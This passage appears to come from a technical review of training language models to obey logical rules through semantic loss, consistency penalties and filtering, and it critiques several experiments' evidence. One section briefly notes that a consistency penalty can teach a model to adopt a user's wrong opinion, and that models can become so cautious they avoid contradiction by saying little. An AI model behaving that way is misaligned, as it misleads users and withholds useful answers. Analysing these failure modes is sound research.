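With all the training data, the penalties halved the share of verbs with a duplicated role on newswire and cut it by nearly two thirds on Brown. Recall rose on both test sets, so labeling fewer phrases, which would also reduce duplicates, doesn't explain the improvement. With 3% of the data, precision rose and recall fell, so labeling fewer phrases may explain part of the improvement there.

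This is some of the best evidence that a soft penalty can work beyond the training distribution, although the numbers are small. The Brown percentages fit a test set of 804 verbs, which would mean that the number with a duplicated role fell from 27 to 10. F1 was lower on Brown than on newswire, and the penalties narrowed that gap only from 9.2 points to 8.2. *Potential and Limitations of LLMs in Capturing Structured Semantics* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists a later supervised labeler that scored 90.0 on newswire and 85.1 on Brown, a gap of about five points.

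Adding the overlap penalty to the other two raised F1 on Brown from 79.42 to 79.80, even though the baseline almost never broke the overlap rule. Li and colleagues (2020) suggest that the penalty widened the margin between correct labels and competing ones, since it acts on probabilities and not only on final answers. However, with the penalty added, the violation rate for the rule against duplicates rose slightly on Brown, from 1.00% to 1.24%.

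The dictionary rule was much harder to teach. On development data, the share of verbs with a role outside PropBank's list fell only from 3.23% to 2.99%. The human labels break this rule 2.34% of the time, which left limited room to improve, but a larger penalty weight reduced F1 considerably without reducing violations much further. The rule was probably harder to teach because it is a long list of separate facts. Learning which roles "lend" takes gives a network little information about "owe", whereas the ban on duplicates is the same for every verb.

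Li and colleagues conjecture that networks learn such constraints mostly by memorization. They point out that the penalized network still duplicated many roles when trained on 3% of the data. The dictionary rule fits this conjecture, but the improvement on Brown suggests that the network learned something more general about duplicates.

The penalties help less when labels are plentiful. On CoNLL-2012, a cleaner dataset about three times as large, they lowered the rate of duplicates from 0.91% to 0.50% but raised F1 by only 0.14 points. This agrees with the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which a penalty helps by narrowing the gap between training and test error, a gap that more labels narrow anyway.

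### When training penalties help

Most papers compare a new penalty only with a network that ignores the rules. *GLUECons* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of penalty with constrained inference on nine tasks. The first, the primal-dual method, uses a fuzzy penalty whose weights adjust during training. The second approximates semantic loss by sampling outputs and measuring what share of the probability obeys the rule. The table shows results for the five language tasks when all the training data is used. Scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the rest.

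| Task | Score without rules | Fuzzy penalty | Sampling penalty | Constrained inference | Violations: no rules / fuzzy / sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about causes | 74.77 | +2.17 | +2.54 | +4.03 | 8.60% / 11.36% / 4.37% |
| Natural language inference | 74.00 | +0.25 | +0.55 | +8.90 | 9.48% / 7.26% / 5.00% |
| Consistent beliefs about entities | 94.90 | +0.94 | −0.29 | +0.21 | 0.22% / 0.16% / 0.01% |
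| Entities and their relations | 90.15 | −1.00 | −0.30 | +3.02 | 20.32% / 16% / 16.7% |
| Marking names in text | 89.56 | +0.97 | −0.17 | +0.61 | 2.19% / 0.99% / 0.16% |

The penalties lowered the violation rate in nine of the ten cases but also lowered the score in four. In the tenth case, the fuzzy penalty made answers about causes more accurate but less consistent. Neither accuracy nor compliance is therefore a reliable measure of the other.

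Penalties helped most when the rule supplied nearly all the supervision. A network that learned to recognize digits only from the sums of pairs reached about 98% accuracy with either penalty, as good as one trained on labeled digits. Constrained inference did not help there, because the untrained network's probabilities held no useful information about the digits.

Penalties also helped when labels were scarce and the rule added outside knowledge. One rule for entities and relations, for example, is that if x works for y, then x is a person and y is an organization. With 20% of the training data, the two penalties raised F1 by 2.42 and 3.36 points on this task, though both had lowered it slightly with all the data. Rules that only require a model's predictions to be consistent with each other gave mixed results. On natural language inference with 10% of the data, the fuzzy penalty added 3.25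 points, but on the beliefs task with 25%, both penalties lowered F1. Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues suggest that a small dataset contains fewer linked examples to which such rules apply.

The violation rates in this comparison are overall rates, so some of the improvement may come from vacuous satisfaction. For example, the drop from 20.32% to about 16% might partly reflect fewer predicted relations.

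### Newer models

In *Neuro-symbolic Training for Spatial Reasoning over Natural Language*, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) tried to use synthetic text to teach a model rules that it would also follow on other text. They used 79 rules, such as "if x is above y, then y is below x". For each question about a synthetic story, they generated the chain of simpler questions that leads to the answer and penalized the model for breaking a rule at any step. They then trained the model further on the dataset they would test it on.

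On ReSQ, a set of realistic descriptions, the penalty raised accuracy from 61.15% to 61.31% for BERT and from 62.30% to 64.43% for Flan-T5, a small text generator. The percentages fit 610 questions, so BERT's improvement was a single question. On StepGame, another synthetic dataset, BERT improved from 40.12% to 44.05% on ten-step questions but declined from 76.78% to 74.58% on four-step questions. Premsri and Kordjamshidi didn't report rule violations, so accuracy on the longer questions may have improved for reasons other than better compliance. GPT-4 scored 77.05% on ReSQ without examples or rule training.

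Larger models still break the rules when researchers simply prompt them. *Promptly Predicting Structures* (Mehta, Pyatkin and Srikumar, 2024) asked models which phrase fills each role of a verb. GPT-4 gave overlapping phrases for 5.6% of the pairs of roles in one dataset and 7.2% in another, although the prompt prohibited overlaps. The 3-billion-parameter T5 did so for 34% and 39%. But when the task was to decide which expressions refer to the same thing, larger models broke transitivity more often on one dataset. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about a tenth of the contradictions that language models found between mathematical sentences were not symmetric.

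Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, tested a version of the role rule on GPT-5. The task was to identify the moral theme of a politician's tweet and the role of each person or thing it mentions, with no role used twice. When they asked about each part separately, GPT-5 repeated a role 82 times, compared with 128 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 also chose roles that didn't fit the theme 735 times, compared with 1,241 for the Llama model.

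Mehta and colleagues, like Pauk and Pacheco, enforced the rules at prediction time instead of training these models with soft rule penalties, even though Srikumar had worked on both earlier penalty papers. A developer can also put permitted roles like PropBank's in the prompt, as *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025) does, so the model doesn't have to memorize them.

The experiments with penalties measure violations well on familiar kinds of text, sometimes over 100,000 examples, but they rarely test a new genre or a rule not used in training. The Brown results include violation counts in a new genre for the ban on duplicated roles, but not for the dictionary rule, because the test data lack the verb senses needed to check it. The main result for a new rule is the small improvement in transitivity after training on symmetry.

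## Fine-tuning language models on facts and rules

Pretrained language models often give answers that contradict one another. LLaMA-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report this example in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* and try to prevent such contradictions by fine-tuning, or training a pretrained model further on a small dataset. They add semantic loss so that the model learns from rules as well as facts. If it learns that an albatross is a bird and that birds can fly, it should infer that an albatross can fly, and later that a cockerel can too.

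### From an answer to a truth value

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. After the prompt "Is a daffodil a flower?", the probability of "yes" can serve as the probability that the statement is true. Suppose this probability is 0.9, and the probability of "yes" after "Is a daffodil mortal?" is 0.3. The rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" then has a semantic loss of 0.99, the same as the shark rule with the same probabilities. The two answers come from separate prompts, but the same parameters produce both, so one gradient step can change both.

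On its own, this penalty has the weakness described earlier, because the model can reduce it by denying that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, a workshop paper that preceded the 2025 one, therefore add the known fact to the rule. The formula becomes "a daffodil is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". Only one of the four rows of the truth table satisfies it, the one where both statements are true, so the loss is

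−log(0.9 × 0.3) = −log 0.9 − log 0.3 = 0.11 + 1.20 = 1.31

Training now raises both probabilities. If the condition is known to be false, as in "a computer is a bird", the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the condition, and the conclusion does not affect the loss.

### Seven entities in training, 85 in testing

Calanzone and colleagues tested their LoCo-LM models on BeliefBank, a collection of true and false statements about everyday things. The training set has 1,072 facts about seven entities: an albatross, a computer, an ant, an adder, an ape, a cypress and a daffodil. The test set has 12,636 facts about 85 other entities, including a cockerel, a giraffe and an oak. The same 2,224 general rules apply to both sets.

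The base model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. In the main experiment, training included the facts that serve as conditions of rules but withheld those that serve only as conclusions. Other runs used a random share of all the facts. Consistency in the table is the conditional satisfaction rate with P taken from the model, so it covers only rules whose condition the model labels true.

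| Facts given in training | Fine-tuning | Consistency | F1, conclusions | F1, all facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| conditions only | ordinary | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| conditions only | semantic loss | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 5% of all facts | ordinary | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 5% of all facts | semantic loss | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10% of all facts | ordinary | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
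| 10% of all facts | semantic loss | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 75% of all facts | ordinary | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 75% of all facts | semantic loss | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With only the conditions as training data, semantic loss raised consistency on the new entities from 0.83 to 0.99, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.72. ConCoRD, a solver that corrects the untuned model's answers, reached 0.91.

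The ordinary baseline failed, with an F1 of 0.03, because about 90% of the facts are false and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on a random 10% of the facts (about 107) was enough to reach a consistency of 0.90 and a slightly higher overall F1 than semantic loss. With 75% of the facts, the gap in consistency between ordinary fine-tuning and semantic loss disappeared.

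### The rule as a source of labels

The gap closes because, once the condition is asserted as a fact, the loss for the daffodil is the sum of two ordinary label losses, one for "a daffodil is a flower" and one for "a daffodil is mortal". A developer could get the same result by using a short program to apply the rules to the known facts, then fine-tuning on every conclusion with cross-entropy. The only difference would be that the logical loss counts a fact several times if it appears in several rules.

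Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the loss in this case is a special kind of cross-entropy. They say that ordinary fine-tuning on 75% of the facts lets a model "cheat" by learning the conclusions directly, which they compare to "memorizing a single row of the truth table". But that same row is the only one that satisfies the asserted rule.

The main experiment therefore compares a model that received labels for the conclusions, through the rules, with one that received none. Neither paper includes the missing control, ordinary fine-tuning on every fact that can be derived from the training facts, with enough balance between true and false statements to prevent the collapse. The 75% run is the closest to this control, and the two methods tie in it. The 2025 paper also reports fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on both conditions and conclusions with ordinary cross-entropy, with poor results. But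 that model's F1 on the *training* entities fell from 0.29 before fine-tuning to 0.14, so it never learned the labels, and the run can't show what effect learning them would have had.

Semantic loss is still convenient because nobody has to work out the conclusions by hand, even though the 1,072 training facts produced 14,005 specific rules. Semantic loss can also use a rule when it is unknown whether the condition is true, which labels can't do, although the model can then satisfy the rule by predicting that the condition is false.

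The test uses 85 new entities but the same rules as training, so a consistency of 0.99 isn't evidence that the model can apply a new rule. It may not even be evidence that the model uses the old ones. A model that learned labels for an albatross could give similar answers about a cockerel just because the two are similar, without using the fact that both are birds. Calanzone and colleagues assume that some transfer of this kind happens, and they measured the similarity between the model's representations of training and test entities. A better test would separate similarity from a rule's condition, for example by including bats, which resemble birds in many ways but aren't covered by rules about birds.

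### Larger models and more rules

In the 2025 paper, Calanzone and colleagues moved to LLaMA models and added rules about negation. A negation rule requires the model to give opposite answers to "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". They trained one model on negation, one on implication with the condition asserted, and one on both. The table shows results on the test entities, averaged over four pairs of answer words, such as "yes" and "no". "Reverse" is the rule "if not Q, then not P", which they tested with negated sentences.

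| Model | F1, facts | If P then Q | Reverse | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 7B, untuned | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, untuned | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 7B, negation | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 7B, implication | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 7B, both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, untuned | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, both | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

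Training on both rules made the 7B model more consistent on average than the untuned 70B model. But the model trained only on implication learned to answer the training questions without learning how negation works, and it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time.

The reverse rule's logical equivalence to the original didn't help much, even though semantic loss gives equivalent formulas the same penalty. "An albatross is not a bird" is a separate prompt with its own probability, and nothing in the implication loss connects it to the prompt without "not". The implication-trained model averaged 0.52 on the reverse rule, but it scored 0.07 when the answer choices were "true" or "false", or "yes" or "no", and 0.96 when they were "correct" or "incorrect", or "right" or "wrong". A model that had learned the rule itself should not depend so heavily on the choice of answer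 words.

Calanzone and colleagues also tested the same models on EntailmentBank, a set of short science arguments such as "the ice melts, and melting is a phase change, so the ice undergoes a phase change". The implication-trained model had a consistency of 0.98 for arguments of every depth, while the untuned model's consistency fell from 0.87 on the shallowest arguments to about 0.6 on the deeper ones. Calanzone and colleagues interpret this as generalization to unseen rules of the same type.

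The models' answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model that says "yes" to everything can't break an if-then rule. Every statement in this test set is true, and with "yes" and "no" as the options, the implication-trained model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none. (The other 78 answers were invalid.) The negation-trained model's results support this explanation. It had no training on implications, yet it answered "yes" to 2,538 statements and scored 0.99. The model trained on both rules, which did say "no" to some statements, scored about 0.68 at every depth. That is below the untuned model on the shallowest arguments and slightly above it on the deepest.

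Another experiment tested whether properties transfer from a class to its members. Training covered six general entities, such as "dog" and "boat", and the test covered 432 more specific ones. F1 for the facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and consistency on implications from 0.41 to 0.80, but consistency on the reverse rule fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The test used only true properties that a class shares with its members, so more frequent "yes" answers could explain part of this gain too.

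### When the penalty is the label loss

Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, claim that fine-tuning on causal reasoning fails without semantic loss. Their prompts describe a graph in sentences like "A causes B. B causes C." and ask whether A causes C. The correct answer is "Yes" if a path of arrows leads from A to C. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, on 50,000 examples. With ordinary cross-entropy, it answered "Yes" to all 50,000 test questions. With semantic loss, it answered a mix of "Yes" and "No" and averaged 70.4% accuracy, which they describe as genuine structural understanding.

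Their penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Yes" if a path exists, and of "No" otherwise. But the same check for a path also produced the labels, so the penalty is cross-entropy on the correct answer, and

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × cross-entropy = (1 + λ) × cross-entropy

As λ rises from 0.05 to 0.30 during training, the penalty only multiplies the ordinary loss by 1.05 to 1.30. Even this has little effect because the optimizer, AdamW, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Semantic loss as the equations define it therefore can't explain why one model collapsed and the other didn't. The cause might be chance differences between runs or a detail of the code that the equations leave out.

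The paper's results for earlier versions support this. With λ fixed at 0.05, the model collapsed and scored 36.8%. With λ fixed at 0.1, it was stable and scored 81.8%, well above the final version. According to the equations, the losses in these two runs differed only by a factor of about 1.05.

(A second task asks whether two variables are d-separated, meaning that the graph makes them independent once certain other variables are known. The printed penalty for this task rewards "Yes" when the variables are *not* separated, which is the wrong answer to the question. This may be a misprint.)

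The accuracy of 70.4% is only slightly above the untuned model's average of 70.1%. It is also below the roughly 72% that always answering "No" would have scored, given that the model that always answered "Yes" averaged 27.7%. The next table uses the paper's counts of right and wrong answers to show how often each model answered "Yes". The first figure in each pair is for the untuned model and the second is for the model tuned with semantic loss.

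| Test set | Share where "Yes" is correct | Said "Yes" when correct | Said "Yes" when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| longer chains | 100% | 57%, 65% | |
| branching graphs | 2.0% | 0%, 0.5% | 0.1%, 0.2% |
| reversed arrows | 2.3% | 35%, 39% | 39%, 43% |
| shuffled sentences | 0.15% | 53%, 60% | 29%, 30% |
| longer names | 34% | 35%, 54% | 20%, 33% |
| adversarial set | 71% | 75%, 83% | 54%, 62% |

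On branching graphs, accuracy rose from 2.0% for the collapsed model to 97.9%, which Deshmukh and Gupta call a breakthrough. But the tuned model found only one of the 196 paths, and always answering "No" would have scored 98.0%. On graphs with reversed arrows, it said "Yes" slightly more often when no path existed than when one did. The adversarial set, which they built to separate reasoning from guesswork, has longer chains, irrelevant nodes and broken paths. There the tuned model said "Yes" more often than the untuned one, but it was no better at telling questions with a path from those without, since the difference between the last two columns is 21 percentage points for both models. Its accuracy was 69.8%, below the 70.8% from always answering "Yes". Only the test with longer names shows some improvement, with the difference rising from 15 points to 21.

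### Learning the answers without the deduction

If a rule penalty often amounts to supplying correct labels, its value depends on what a model learns from them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using a test of deduction. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is happy"), some rules ("if happy and smart, then kind") and a query ("Is Alice kind?"). The adjectives carry no meaning, so only the rules matter. Training used correct labels for about half a million problems, with no rule penalty.

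The model, BERT, is capable of solving these problems. Zhang and colleagues proved it by choosing parameters by hand so that each layer of the network carries out one step of deduction. The hand-built network solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then tested whether training would find such a solution, using two ways of generating problems:

- Rules first: pick facts and rules at random, then compute the answer.
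- Answers first: decide which statements are true, then pick rules that agree.

Both methods can generate every possible problem, though with different frequencies. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps that a problem requires.

| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rules first | rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
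| rules first | answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| answers first | answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| answers first | rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| both | both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| both | answers first, altered | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

When trained on problems from one of two generators, BERT was nearly perfect on problems from that generator but sometimes close to guessing on problems from the other. After training on both, its accuracy still fell on problems from a slightly altered generator that allowed more alternative proofs.

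The network had learned surface correlates of the answer, such as the number of rules in the problem. Adding a rule can create a new proof but never removes one, so a query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. Among the rules-first problems with 80 rules, 93% of the answers were "true". Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in most problems, and accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But they had to generate ten times as many problems, and balancing one combination of three such correlates would take at least 56 times as many. They concluded that removing all such correlates is infeasible.

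The pattern seen in BERT, an older model, also appears in recent small networks. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on tasks about tree structures. The models performed almost perfectly on familiar structures but much worse on deeper ones. Training them to write out intermediate steps almost always helped.

The training method also seems to matter. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on synthetic logic problems and tested it on ZebraLogic, a separate set of logic puzzles. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 64.7% to 4.1%. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected format, because 4.1% is very low for a multiple-choice test. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching the right answer without prescribing the steps, raised accuracy to 75.1%. Rewarding only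 the answer's format resulted in 62.5%, so the improvement depended on rewarding correct answers. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports similar transfer in a transformer that trained on problems of at most four steps and also solved problems of up to 11.

Neither of these studies used a soft rule penalty. They suggest that language models can learn deductions that carry over to new problems, but that training them to work through the steps is more effective than training them on labeled conclusions.

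### Leaving the deduction to a program

Another option is to use the network only to read the text and have a program apply the rules. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming*, built a system of this kind, DSR-LM, for stories about families. A story might mention that Dorothy went to her brother Rich's party and that Rich has a daughter, Kim. The system has to work out that Kim is Dorothy's niece, in three steps:

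1. RoBERTa reads a few sentences at a time and gives probabilities for the relation between each pair of people.
2. A program combines the relations with rules such as "a brother's daughter is a niece" and multiplies the probabilities. If "brother" has a probability of 0.9 and "daughter" 0.8, "niece" gets 0.72.
3. Training compares the final answer with the correct one and adjusts both RoBERTa and the weights of the rules.

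The rule penalty is an extra term that measures the probability that the predicted relations break constraints such as "if A is B's father, then B is A's son or daughter". Two more constraints apply to the learned rules. One requires, for example, that a brother's daughter be a female relative.

Training used stories that need two or three relations, and testing used stories that need up to ten. Accuracy was 61.0% with the penalty and 51.5% without it, and the standard deviations of 2.6 and 0.6 are too small to explain the difference. This is among the better results for a soft penalty on inputs unlike the training data. But the ablation removed the constraints on relations and on rules together, so it doesn't show which mattered.

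The program handles the longer chains, not the network. A version without a language model, given the correct relations as input, scored 98.8% on chains of four to ten. Most errors come from reading the story. RoBERTa identified single relations correctly 84.7% of the time, and if its errors were independent, it would get all ten relations in a long story right only about 19% of the time. The penalty probably helps by making this reading more reliable. Training labels cover only the final answer, so a constraint that links "father" to "son or daughter" adds information about the relations in between. In this respect, the result resembles the experiments in which networks learned digits from sums.

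### Rules about generated text

Scoring the answer to a yes/no question requires the probability of only one word. When a model writes a whole sentence, the probability of each word depends on all the words before it, and the exact probability that the sentence satisfies a rule is usually impossible to compute. Even calculating the probability that a particular word appears in tenth place requires summing over every possible sequence of nine preceding words.

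Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, approximate it near one sentence at a time:

1. Let the model write a sentence.
2. At each position, try every alternative word and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. This gives the probability of each word given all the others.
3. Treat these probabilities as independent, as in ordinary semantic loss, and pass them through the rule's circuit.
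4. Use the negative logarithm of the result as the penalty.

The penalty therefore acts mainly on rule-breaking sentences similar to those the model tends to write. Sentences the model rarely writes have little influence on the penalty, so training can leave violations in them uncorrected.

On Sudoku grids with ten empty cells, the penalty raised the share of correct solutions from 22.4% to 28.2% for a network that fills in one cell at a time. On a task of finding the optimal route across a map, the share of valid routes rose from 76.6% to 79.0% and the share of optimal routes from 62.0% to 66.0%. These gains are modest, and the tests used the same kinds of data as training.

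In the more interesting experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text generator, with the rule that its text should contain no word from a list of slurs and profanities. They added the penalty to SGEAT, an existing method that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its own non-toxic text. They also tested word banning, which sets the probability of every listed word to zero when the model generates text. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the table shows how often an automated classifier judged at least one of them toxic.

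| Training | All prompts | All prompts, with ban | Toxic prompts | Toxic prompts, with ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 34.1% | 27.9% | 67.3% | 57.9% |
| SGEAT | 14.1% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 27.1% |
| SGEAT and penalty | 9.8% | 9.2% | 20.1% | 18.7% |

On toxic prompts, the penalty reduced the toxicity rate from 35.7% to 20.1%, while the ban reduced it only to 27.1%. The ban already removes every listed word, so the penalty must also have reduced toxicity that didn't involve those words. This is a useful kind of generalization, but it isn't the same as learning the rule. Adding the ban to the model trained with the penalty still lowered the rate a little, which suggests that this model continued to write some of the listed words.

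### How strong a signal a rule provides

Pretraining alone doesn't make language models obey simple rules. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* tested 12 pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It measured how often a model was more likely to obey a rule than random answers would be. For negation, every model met that standard only 16% to 23% of the time.

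Larger models did worse on if-then rules such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal". The rate fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma model to 45% for the largest, and it also fell in the other two model families. In the paper's tests, small models tended to give the general conclusion a higher probability than the specific condition, and large models did the reverse.

Vacuous satisfaction may explain part of this. Random answers obey an if-then rule three quarters of the time, so a model passes whenever its probability of a violation is below 0.25. A model that gives the condition a probability below 0.25 always passes, whatever it predicts about the conclusion, while one that gives the condition 0.9 passes only if it gives the conclusion more than about 0.72. If larger models are more certain of specific facts, the test is harder for them.

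The same baseline gives a rule's informativeness in bits, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of assignments that satisfy the rule.

| Formula | Share of assignments that satisfy it | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| if P and Q, then R | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| if P then Q | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| exactly one of P and Q | 1/2 | 1 |
| P, and if P then Q | 1/4 | 2 |

Calanzone and colleagues used the formula in the last row, which asserts the condition along with the rule. When both probabilities are 0.5, the plain rule pushes P down and Q up with a strength of 0.67 each, while the asserted version pushes each up with a strength of 2. Most of the training signal in their method therefore comes from the fact rather than the rule.

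*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* proves that if a model is at least as likely to obey a rule as random answers are, the gradient of the semantic loss is at most 2 to the power of the rule's informativeness times the gradient of the probability of obeying the rule. Informativeness appears in this bound but cancels out of the exact gradient, which depends on the model's current probability of obeying the rule. Ordinary next-word training specifies every word, so no formula over the same predictions can be more informative. The paper suggests that replacing next-word training with weaker rules may not give a stronger signal, and that rules may be more useful for choosing which examples to train on, but it doesn't test either idea by training models.

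## Training language models to agree with themselves

Some rules concern only how a model's answers relate to one another. A model that answers "yes" to "Is a shark a fish?" should also answer "yes" to "Do sharks count as fish?" and to "I'm fairly sure sharks are mammals. Is a shark a fish?" It should answer "no" to "Is it false that a shark is a fish?" The symmetry and transitivity penalties for natural language inference were early examples of training on such rules. A program can check these rules without labels by comparing the model's answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

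### One objective in three forms

Pres and colleagues wrote down a general objective for such rules in *Position*. For a group of related prompts, a consistency function φ compares the model's sampled answers:

φ = 0 if "R(prompts) → S(answers)" holds, and −1 if it does not

R is a relation between the prompts, such as "the same question with a different opinion from the user". S is the relation that the answers should then have, such as "the same meaning". Because R depends only on the prompts, the model can't satisfy the rule vacuously by making R false.

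Developers can use φ in three ways:

1. As a hard constraint, they maximize the ordinary training objective over only those parameters that give consistent answers.
2. As a regularizer, they add λ × (average φ) to the ordinary objective.
3. As a projection, they use posterior regularization, which subtracts the distance between the model's distribution over answers and the closest consistent one.

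The last two are penalties from earlier sections in a new setting. The average of φ is minus the probability of an inconsistent set of answers, so the regularizer is the simple violation penalty. For the projection, the closest consistent distribution is the model's own with the inconsistent combinations removed and the rest scaled up. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model is −log(probability that the answers are consistent), which is semantic loss. (*Position* prints a plus sign before the distance, which would reward inconsistency. The original 2010 method has a minus.)

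The relation S also has to be right. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues require the model to call one of two contradictory statements true and the other false. This is too strict, because "a shark is a mammal" and "a shark is a bird" contradict each other but are both false.

### Why the ordinary loss has to stay

A model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer in response to a paraphrase or an opinion, so its penalty for those rules is zero. It breaks the negation rule, but a model can satisfy that rule by answering "yes" to every plain statement and "no" to every negated one.

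Even without such a collapse, the penalty can pull a model toward the wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.6 when the user states no opinion and 0.1 when the user states a wrong one. If we sample one answer in each case, the two differ with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The gradient of this penalty pushes the 0.6 down with strength 0.8 and the 0.1 up with strength only 0.2, so the model mostly learns to give the wrong answer even when the user states no opinion. If training could move the two probabilities directly, both would end at 0 if their sum started below 1, and both at 1 if it started above.

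An ordinary loss on the plain question can prevent this. If labels hold the first probability at 0.9, the penalty pushes the second up with strength 0.8, and the model can remove the disagreement only by resisting the user. If developers instead train for consistency in a separate, later step, Pres and colleagues recommend limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. They also warn of models so cautious that they avoid contradiction by saying little.

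### Filtering instead of penalizing

In most experiments with language models, researchers generate answers, select or construct a consistent set, and fine-tune the model on that set with cross-entropy rather than a logical penalty. Filtering is close to the projection, because discarding inconsistent combinations leaves samples from exactly the consistent distribution closest to the model's. However, the samples stay fixed while the model changes, and filtering can't add consistent combinations that the model never produces.

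Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, used filtering to make a model agree with its own judgments. They asked it a question ("What is 7 + 8?") and then asked it to check the answer ("7 + 8 = 15, true or false?"). A model could pass by always approving its own answers, so they asked for a wrong answer half the time in some tasks and shuffled the order of two options in others. A model that always gives the same reply then scores about 50%. In June 2023, GPT-4 averaged 76% over five tasks.

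They fine-tuned Alpaca-30B, an open model, on the consistent pairs, then repeated the process twice with newly generated pairs. A control called self-training used all the pairs, including the inconsistent ones. The table shows the percentage of consistent pairs.

| Test | Untuned | Self-training | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the six training tasks | 65.1 | 63.4 | 94.1 |
| questions from a different collection | 71.4 | 68.3 | 86.1 |
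| new writing styles | 65.9 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| new categories of harmful questions | 75.3 | 75.7 | 89.9 |

This is good evidence of transfer to new content, but every test used the same relation, between an answer and the model's judgment of it.

Agreement can also raise accuracy if the two kinds of answer have different errors. If a model answers correctly 70% of the time and independently judges answers correctly 75% of the time, 87.5% of the answers it approves are right. If it approves its own mistakes, keeping only the approved answers doesn't help. Li and colleagues found improvements on most tasks, but consistency could rise while accuracy fell. In one task, the model had to change a single number in an equation to reach a given total. Its accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.1% in the first round, then fell to 47.5% by the third. Between the first and third rounds, its consistency rose from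 82.4% to 97.0%.

### Working out what follows from a claim

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to implications and contradictions. A model starts from a claim and writes statements that follow from it or contradict it. The model gives each statement a probability of being true, and a program picks the most probable assignment of "true" and "false" that respects the logical relations. Fine-tuning then uses that assignment.

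Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "a shark is a mammal", 0.1 to the implied statement "a shark feeds its young milk", and 0.9 to the contradicting statement "a shark is a fish". If the first claim is true, the milk statement must be true and the fish statement false, and this assignment scores 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the claim is false, the other two can each be true or false, and the best assignment scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The program therefore marks the claim as false, which corrects the model. But if the model had assigned 0.9 to the milk statement and 0.2 to the fish statement, the best scores would have been 0.432 with the claim true and 0.288 with it false, and training would have reinforced the mistake.

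With Llama-2-7B, this raised accuracy on new claims about people and things from 71.7% to 83.5%, without any labels. Leaving out the consistency check gave 77.5%. Training only on the starting claims gave 80.0%, so much of the gain didn't depend on implications. The exact contribution of the logic is uncertain because the standard deviations were about 3 to 5 points over three runs.

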